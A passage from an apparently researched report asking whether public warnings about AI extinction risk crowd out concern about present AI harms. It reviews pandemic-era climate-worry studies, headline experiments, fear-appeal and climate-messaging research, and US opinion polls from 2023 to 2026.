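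Weber's account also gives reasons to doubt that extinction would take up much of the pool. She argues that people react strongly to dangers they have experienced and weakly to distant, abstract ones that experts describe to them, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, add that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and that extinction messages have not produced sustained mobilisation. But Weber also reviews research by Paul Slovic and others in which people most dreaded hazards that were catastrophic and beyond their control. Extinction by AI fits that description closely, so the theory alone doesn't settle how much of the pool it would take up.

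### Climate concern during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a much better test than a farm exercise because a frightening new threat arrived within weeks, in countries where researchers were already measuring concern about climate change. Researchers had reason to expect that concern to drop, since several studies had found that people in Britain and the United States became less concerned about climate change after the 2008 recession.

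*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares a survey of 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019 with a repeat survey of 1,858 of them in the second half of June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. A third of the sample had dropped out, but the comparison is still stronger than one between two different groups.

The researchers asked four questions about how serious climate change is, and the average answer detectably changed on only one. The average rating of how serious it is for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. On four of five questions about whether climate change is real and caused by humans, people moved very slightly towards saying that it is. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future, people chose COVID-19 over climate change by 43% to 42% for the UK, but chose climate change by 45% to 40%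 for Europe and by 55% to 33% for the world.

Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets sent from the UK, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. So people talked about climate change much less without coming to think it less serious.

Other events in the 14 months between the surveys might have sustained concern about climate change, including school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests, Australian wildfires and a British law committing the country to net-zero emissions. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these events offset the pandemic's effect, because only about 3% of the sample said that they or a family member had taken part in the strikes or protests, and people who had heard of the events did not change their views more than others.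 They suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If that is the reason, the result applies less well to AI, because few people in 2023 had worried about AI for long enough for the worry to become permanent.

Weber co-authored the most thorough test of her theory. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared the hypothesis that worry is finite with the hypothesis that attention is, using data from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes the data as about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. The researchers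 concluded that "worry begets worry" after finding that people who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change.

That slogan overstates a small effect. In the regression tables for *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, worry about climate change rose by 0.01 for each step up in COVID-19 cases, while thinking about it fell by 0.01. Worry about the economy rose by 0.06. These results are better evidence that worry about climate change held steady than that the pandemic increased it.

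Tweets and news articles about economic problems and unemployment also became more common as those about COVID-19 did, while those about climate change and terrorism became rarer. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so stories about the pandemic often covered unemployment too. It is unclear whether extinction risk and present harms are similarly connected, which matters for the distraction hypothesis. Both involve the same technology, and often the same companies and regulators. But extinction talk doesn't cause unemployment the way a lockdown does, and a journalist can easily write about extinction risk or present harms without mentioning the other.

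Other measures of attention also fell sharply. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly during the autumn wildfires and droughts, and then dropped again.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, reached the opposite conclusion to Sisco and colleagues after analysing tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. According to the abstract, as quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The finite pool of worry* (2022), the tweets became less negative and expressed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. The emotion in tweets is a closer measure of worry than the number of tweets. But tweets show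 only what people chose to post, and the people still posting about climate change in April 2020 may not have been the ones posting a year earlier.

The amount of attention a risk gets may affect how much people worry about it. CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, who found that briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth tackling. A topic that disappears from the news for long enough might therefore come to seem less dangerous, even if no other worry has replaced it. The pandemic studies covered a period of months, so they could have missed a slower decline in worry.

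The remaining tests had mixed results. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports that during the pandemic, climate concern fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. It also cites an experiment by Genschel and co-authors, in which Europeans who read a message mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than those who read about climate change alone. Support for a policy might fall while worry holds steady, so measuring worry alone could miss an effect.

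Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own telephone survey covered 2,014 adults in Ukraine in the autumn of 2023. Just over half said that the war had changed their lives completely. Of these, 56% were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected least. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and region. But anxious people may give high answers to both questions, so the survey isn't enough to establish that the war made anyone more worried about the weather.

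Most of these tests set an immediate danger against a distant one. The distraction hypothesis requires the distant danger to reduce concern about the immediate one, which is harder. If a deadly virus and three months of lockdown barely changed how serious British people thought climate change was, a few articles about extinction seem unlikely to make Americans stop worrying about their jobs.

### Three experiments with headlines

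Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

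Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not tone.

Everyone then rated statements about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms and its benefits. The researchers asked for three kinds of judgement:

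- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI will cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 asked only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the answers might mix up how likely people thought an outcome was with how bad they thought it would be. They asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2, and about capability, likelihood and impact in Study 3.

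The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. A positive number means readers gave higher ratings, and a dash means the article gives no estimate. The figures in brackets are p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The table shows the p-values they adjusted for this.

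| Judgement | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
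| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

People who read the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing catastrophe, and in Study 1 they also thought it more capable of causing present harms. The second effect would support catalysis, but it was smaller in Study 3 and did not hold after the adjustment. It may also have come from reading any alarming text about AI, since the control group read nothing.

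Only one result looks like crowding out. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. After adjustment, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It isn't trivial, at about 5% of the width of the scale, compared with 7% for the rise in perceived capability for catastrophe in Study 1. The same readers seemed, if anything, to think present harms were more likely. Perhaps biased software or a lost job looked less serious next to human extinction.

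Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. It found a rise of 0.11, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is well outside that range. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a real difference between countries could explain the different results, but chance is the simpler explanation. A plain average of the two studies gives a fall of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

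The impact question may be a poor measure of how people weigh one harm against another. People in Study 3 rated the potential impact of AI's existential risks about the same as that of its present harms and its benefits. They probably meant that each subject was important, not that biased decisions matter about as much as a catastrophe for all of humanity. If so, we can learn little about how people weigh these harms from either the fall in Study 2 or its absence in Study 3.

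People distinguished more between risks when asked about capability and likelihood. They rated present harms well above catastrophe, and the extinction headlines did not reverse this order. In a University of Zurich statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That wording fits the evidence better than the article's title does. Hoes and Gilardi likewise claim only, in the results section, that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

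### From five headlines to months of news

An experiment in which people read five headlines and answer questions immediately afterwards can detect a quick reaction, but not the effect of hearing the same warning for months from Nobel laureates, company chiefs and worried relatives. The effect might build up with repetition, or it might wear off within hours.

The control group had also heard the warnings already, because eight months of news had followed the extinction statement by February 2024. If the events of 2023 had made people care less about bias, the control group would have cared less too, and the comparison would have missed the change. The experiments measure the effect of five more headlines on people who already know the argument.

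Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but paid participants may follow news about AI more closely than other people do. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, this matters less for the difference between groups than for the finding that the public as a whole ranks present harms first. National opinion polls are a better guide to that ranking.

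Failing to find an effect also does not show that the effect is negligible. To show that, a researcher would decide in advance what size of fall would matter, then test whether the data exclude a fall that large. Hoes and Gilardi do not report such an equivalence test. The interval for impact in Study 3 provides some of the same information, since it makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, and the likelihood result implies much the same limit. Anyone who thinks a smaller fall would matter can still hold the distraction hypothesis.

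The design also leaves out the displacement that the pandemic studies found. In real life, someone with ten minutes for the news may read about extinction instead of facial recognition. In the experiments, the control group read no stories at all, so nobody gave up a story about facial recognition to read about extinction. Participants still worried about present harms when asked directly, but they might have thought about those harms less often if they'd had fewer chances to read about them. Similarly, British Twitter users stopped mentioning the climate but told survey researchers that it was as serious as ever.

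Hoes and Gilardi collected some evidence that bears on action as well as opinion. Their 19 outcomes include support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign one and, in Study 2, support for AI governance and policies. They also asked how important other societal issues are, which would help to show whether fear of AI reduces concern about unrelated issues such as climate change. The main article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. The petition results matter most for practical preparation, since people can rate a harm as likely without acting on it.

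Surveys of this kind also can't settle the dispute about institutions, because respondents don't decide how foundations award grants or how ministers spend their time. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that shared stories about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do, which could happen even if the public never changed its mind.

After the article appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of extinction talk, said publicly that he had been wrong to think it distracted from present harms, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individuals' opinions from the coalitions that try to influence policy, and said that fears about the coalitions had not come true either. In his view, since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, AI safety campaigners and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's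 work, though they have mostly been unwilling to work together.

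## When alarm leads people to act: health and climate research

Public worry helps a country prepare only if some people act on it, for example by writing to a legislator, backing a tax or signing up for a course. Few researchers have studied whether AI warnings lead people to do such things. However, health researchers have been testing frightening messages since the 1950s, and climate researchers have more recently compared messages by whether they win support for a policy or persuade people to give some time. These results need some adjusting before they apply to AI, because people can't protect themselves from an AI takeover as they can from tetanus.

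### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

A fear appeal is a message that frightens people in order to get them to do something. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed the extended parallel process model in the early 1990s to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes people going through these steps:

1. They judge the threat: how bad the danger is (severity) and how likely it is to reach them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
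2. If the threat worries them, they judge efficacy: whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. If the message doesn't tell them, they rely on experience and on what they already believe.
3. If efficacy seems greater than the threat, they deal with the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour. If the threat seems greater, they deal with their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them.

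The size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether the reaction is useful. Witte calls the point where threat exceeds efficacy the critical point. Suppose a man rates his ability to cope with some danger at 5 out of 10. Raising the threat from 2 to 4 would make him more likely to act, but raising it to 7 would make him give up. A woman who rates her ability at 9 would become more likely to act after both increases.

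A hypothetical newspaper column tells readers that AI will probably kill them and their children within ten years, and that no government can stop the companies building it. A reader who believes this looks for something she could do and finds nothing, so she stops reading about AI or decides that the columnist is a crank. She might look indifferent to a pollster, even though the column frightened her badly.

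The second column describes the same danger and adds that the reader's state senate will vote Thursday on funding for inspectors who test AI models before release. It also says that her senator is undecided and that phone calls changed a similar vote last year, and it gives the number to call. The threat is as great as before, but she now has a five-minute task that might help, so she is more likely to call.

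Like the first column, the extinction statement gave ordinary readers nothing to do. But efficacy depends on the reader, since a minister who took the statement seriously could set up a body to test AI models and a nurse could not.

A warning can also fail at the first step, when people judge how serious the threat is to them. In 1988 two US agencies announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, so people should have felt able to act, yet the public barely responded. People underestimated how serious radon was and assumed that their own homes had less of it than average. Similarly, if readers think extinction by AI is science fiction, giving them a phone number to call won't help.

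Witte's example of nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity. Most of these people wanted to hear about preparation rather than estimates of the risk, high or low.

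### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message on a subject such as smoking, HIV or road safety, and a comparison group received a milder message or none. The researchers averaged each sample's results for attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one number.

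The frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35), enough to take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile. Results varied between samples far more than chance would explain, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

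Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Feature of the fear appeal | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No statement about efficacy | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Stresses severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses personal risk only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
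| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

Catastrophe warnings mostly stress severity. In the health experiments, such messages changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could have been zero (−0.08 to 0.42). Amodei's 2025 forecast about jobs also told people who was at risk and how soon. On this evidence, a job-loss warning like that has a better chance of changing what people do. However, the table compares different studies, and studies of one-time actions may differ from studies of repeated ones in other ways.

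A 1965 experiment by Powell, included in the collection, compared threats to different people. A threat to the listener's family moved attitudes strongly in the intended direction (0.84), a threat to the listener moved them in the opposite direction (−0.52), and a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, so the results are weak evidence, but the threat to the nation is the closest of the three to a warning about humanity.

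The evidence for Witte's critical point is weaker than the evidence for efficacy. Across 21 samples in which researchers used at least three levels of fear, the highest level did no better or worse than the middle one (−0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). This average mixes people with high and low efficacy, and Witte's model predicts a decline only when efficacy is limited. One of the larger experiments, by Chu in 1966, separated the two groups. The strongest message had its largest advantage over the moderate one in the low-efficacy group, where the model predicts it should do worst. Campaigners who keep making a warning more frightening are probably wasting their effort, but they may not be doing any harm.

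Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had already reached a stricter conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not just what they said they thought or intended. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect size of 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (0.71). Peters and his colleagues advise campaigners to use threats only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

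Six studies are limited evidence, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found a positive effect even without any statement about efficacy. Much of the conflict comes from what each team measured. Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. They also sorted messages by whether the text mentioned efficacy, not by whether readers felt capable. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus already knows what an injection is and where to get one, so the leaflet can work without explaining it. Few people have similar knowledge about AI. A reader of an extinction warning is more like the people with low efficacy in the six studies, for whom threat had no effect.

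By 2018 researchers on both sides agreed that frightening messages have at best small effects on people who doubt they can act, unless something also raises their confidence. They still disagreed about whether such messages backfire. Dolores Albarracín, senior researcher on the larger analysis, didn't recommend fear by itself either. She said teaching people the skills they need would probably work better in most contexts, according to Medical Xpress's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015).

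Few studies have measured behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for information. Only one of the 54 studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared two flipcharts about tetanus, one with a fear appeal and one without, and found no difference in uptake.

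### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than tetanus, because one person's efforts make almost no difference to it and most of the remedies are political. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature. Everyone then reported their belief in climate change, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a climate fact on social media.

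The last outcome required some work. People could search screens of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a real tree. Half completed all eight.

One of the 11 messages was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change. It increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message, and it did so even among people who doubted climate change. It did not increase tree planting and seems to have reduced it. It also reduced support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

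The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so people doing the online survey may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the exercises increased planting, but the gloomy text was not among them. It is therefore doubtful that gloom discourages effort, but the study gives no reason to think that gloom increases it.

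The result on policy support is more worrying for people who warn about AI. Belief in climate change averaged 85.7 on a 100-point scale, so doubters were a minority. Doubt about extinction by AI is probably more common, judging by the Zurich headline experiments. If gloomy messages make doubters less supportive of climate policy, similar messages about AI might reduce support for AI policy among a larger share of the public, which would fit Amodei's complaint about a backlash. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

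A warning that spreads as widely as Coxon's resignation posts can reach people with the power to act on it. But gloomy messages increase sharing more than any other response, so the number of views or shares overstates how much action will follow.

In 2009, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found a similar pattern with pictures in *Fear Won't Do It*. In two studies, frightening images of climate change attracted people's attention but generally failed to engage them personally. The psychologists Schwarz and Clore, quoted in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, give a reason: fear alone doesn't predict what people will do, because a frightened person might sell shares, check the weather forecast or run.

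Hopeful messages have done better where the action is political. *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), participants were given real opportunities to act, including signing up for newsletters, writing to their representatives and donating money. The most consistently effective approach was telling people that acting together works and feels good, which increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

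That is a large effect for a short online exercise. In the 63-country study, the exercise that increased policy support the most, writing a letter for a child to read in the future, added only 2.6 points. The two studies measured different things, but telling people that collective action works also increased policy support in the earlier study, among those who already believed in climate change at least moderately. This is similar to Witte's idea of efficacy, but applied to a group instead of an individual.

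Hopeful messages might not work on people who see no danger. In the six health studies, efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high, and many of the Americans who responded to the hopeful climate message had presumably been worried for years. An AI campaign that promised success to people who had never heard of the problem might fail. If so, a campaign needs warnings to make people see the danger and hopeful messages to get them to act.

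Environmental bodies widely promote calculators that tell people their carbon footprint, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 tournament of climate messages, found that this feedback did not change behaviour. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a linked experiment in which academics and members of the public predicted the results for the American participants. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. These results are a reason to be less confident that talk of doom either paralyses people or mobilises them.

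### When one measure displaces another

Besides the finite pool of worry, Weber described a single-action bias, in which people who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then skip further steps that would help. The first step may relieve the worry without removing much of the risk. A voter alarmed by warnings about AI might sign a petition to pause it, feel that she has done her part, and pay no attention to a proposal for wage insurance.

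Behavioural researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested something similar for policies in six experiments published in 2019. They asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some people could also choose a "nudge", a rule that signs households up for renewable energy unless they opt out. Such rules cost people almost nothing but cut emissions much less than a tax would.

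In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% supported the carbon tax when it was the only choice, compared with 55% when the nudge was also on offer. In a later experiment that described the tax as more painful, adding the nudge reduced support from 45% to 26%. When the extra choice was instead a nudge towards saving for retirement, support for the tax stayed at 44%. The easy measure displaced the hard one only when both addressed the same problem, so people weren't just reluctant to choose two policies.

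People who considered the tax first were no less likely to support the nudge afterwards. The nudge's effect on support for the tax was easy to reverse. In the last experiment, 60% of people supported the tax after considering the nudge, compared with 72% when the researchers also told them how little the nudge would achieve. Telling people that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes worked equally well. Neither piece of information reduced support for the nudge.

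The choices were hypothetical, but the researchers repeated the test on 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. The tax was supported by 76% of those who considered it first and 59% of those who considered the nudge first. This matters for AI because it suggests that experience in government does little to prevent this effect.

If the same thing happens with AI, cheap measures that seem to address the risk threaten practical preparation more than frightening talk does. A voluntary agreement between a government and an AI company to test models costs taxpayers little. Legislators who had just announced one might feel less need for a tax to support displaced workers. The experiments suggest that this would happen only if they saw both measures as ways of "dealing with AI". If they saw extinction and unemployment as separate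 problems, as people saw climate change and pensions, a measure against one should not affect support for the other.

Swoboda and colleagues suggest that thinking about extinction can bring AI's smaller dangers to mind. This can happen only if people group the dangers together, which is also the condition under which one policy displaced another. That complicates the case that alarm about extreme AI risk encourages practical preparation.

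The 63-country study contains some evidence against displacement. In the control group and all 11 other groups, people who supported climate policy more strongly, or who were willing to share information, also planted more trees. But people who care about the climate are probably more likely to do all three, so the correlation doesn't show what they would have done if the researchers had not asked about policy first.

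### From personal protection to public policy

Most of the health studies are about whether people will protect themselves. Only 13 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis concerned the environment or society, and the effect there was 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Frightening messages probably help causes of this kind, but how much is very uncertain.

Witte's model also fits collective dangers badly in one respect. She gives the example of people who live near a nuclear reactor and feel unable to do anything about it. Some deny the risk, some ignore it and some join angry protests, and she counts all three as ways of managing fear. Anger at a health campaign achieves nothing for a smoker, but a protest may be the most useful action available to people near a reactor, since only the government or the operator can make the reactor safer. The health research may therefore underestimate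 what frightened people without an obvious remedy can achieve in politics.

Support for climate policies already averaged 72% across the 63 countries before any message had an effect, and a majority supported them in every country, so persuading the public may not be the difficulty. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that governments may have to act first, because messages to individuals change so little.

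Who gives the warning could matter too. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspect that fear appeals work better from a respected public institution or a friend than from a company with something to gain, but too few studies described the source for them to check. Several of the best-known AI warnings came from people who run AI companies.

Fear appeals also worked about half as well for repeated actions as for one-time ones. A phone call about a vote is a one-time action, but a retraining programme or a regulator needs funding every year.

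The health research is also limited evidence on crowding out or catalysis, because Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as effective if people moved towards whatever it recommended. By that measure, a frightening leaflet about smoking succeeds if people smoke less, whether or not they also start wearing seat belts. Similarly, a warning that recommends a pause in AI development may win support for a pause without helping schools or laid-off workers. A warning is more likely to lead to retraining if it recommends retraining, as Amodei's forecast about jobs did and the extinction statement did not.

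## What the public wants done about AI

Pollsters have asked Americans the same few questions about AI since 2023, so their results show which worries grew after the warnings and which didn't. Polls can't isolate the effect of a message as an experiment can, but they cover the whole country, and some also show what worried people want the government to do.

### Repeated questions, 2023 to 2026

Pew Research Center asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. According to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 38% were more concerned than excited in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. The figure had reached 52% by the start of August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came during that 14-point rise, but so did the months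 when many people first tried a chatbot. Pew didn't ask the question between those two dates, so the data can't show how much each contributed.

Worry about extinction fluctuated more. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov found 43% that November. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to a summary by the marketing site MarketingProfs. YouGov then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

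The table shows these results alongside questions about jobs. Two come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose March 2026 survey repeated questions from April 2025.

| Pollster | Share of Americans who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (Aug) | 51% (Aug) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
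| YouGov | are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (Nov) | 36% (Dec) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| YouGov | are concerned about losing their job or hours to AI (workers only) | 35% (July) | 35% (March), 34% (Aug) | 35% (June) | – |
| Pew Research Center | expect AI to mean fewer US jobs over 20 years | – | 64% (Aug) | – | 71% (June) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | – | – | 56% (April) | 70% (March) |
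| Quinnipiac University Poll | fear that AI will make their own job obsolete | – | – | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |

Worry about extinction fell by ten points and then regained seven, while workers' worry about their own jobs never moved by more than one point. If people had a fixed amount of worry for AI, worry about jobs should have risen as worry about extinction fell, and if thinking about extinction brought jobs to mind, the two should have fallen together. The later YouGov polls covered only about 1,100 people each, and fewer workers, so a small effect in either direction might not be detectable, but a large one probably would be.

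YouGov's June 2025 poll came a month after Amodei forecast losses of entry-level white-collar jobs. The results show little sign that his warning had an effect. Workers were as worried about their own jobs as in 2023, and the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%.

Fear for jobs grew over the following months. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and was highest among the youngest adults, at 81%. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* puts fear for one's own job at 30%, up from 21%. Executives kept warning of job losses during this period, but young workers in exposed occupations were also finding it harder to get hired, and the polls don't show how much of the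 fear came from each. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the sharpest drop among young adults.

### The polls of September and October 2026

Pollsters asked about extinction again after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. In mid-September, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported on a survey that *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) attributes to *Politico*. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival. Both figures are much higher than YouGov's 43% from the year before, but the pollsters had asked about different things.

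| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 43% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

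A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably agree with the last two statements and reject the second. Someone could also think that AI threatens human survival without believing it will end the human race. The words "terrified" and "fear" came from headline writers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which ran a news agency's account of the *Politico* poll, refers more soberly to a moderate risk.

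Other changes to the question matter less than one might expect. After critics complained that YouGov's first extinction poll had primed people by mentioning the "profound risks" in the pause letter, YouGov ran another a week later. YouGov says the new version moved the pause question to the end, first asked about human extinction from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%.

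The best evidence that fear of extinction really grew comes from comparing groups within YouGov's polls. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Nearly all the growth was among liberals, and some of it may have come before September.

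Any effect of the September warnings on public opinion about the speed of AI development is hard to detect. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63%, 19% and 2%, with another 16% unsure.

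Those unsure answers make the two polls harder to compare. Among people who gave Pew a definite opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, against about 65% in the AP-NORC poll. People without a firm view probably choose "about right" when a poll has no "unsure" option, so the gap isn't good evidence that people had become less concerned by September. Quinnipiac's survey, also from late September, offered four courses of action instead of three opinions about speed. In that survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, a total of 77%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

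In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, also little changed from March. So the month's warnings may have raised worry about extinction, at least among liberals, without changing what Americans thought AI was doing to their own lives.

### Extinction and jobs, side by side

The September polls also help to test whether fear of extinction displaced concern for workers. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce. In October, a month after extinction had dominated the headlines, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that lower shares saw a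 threat in competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%).

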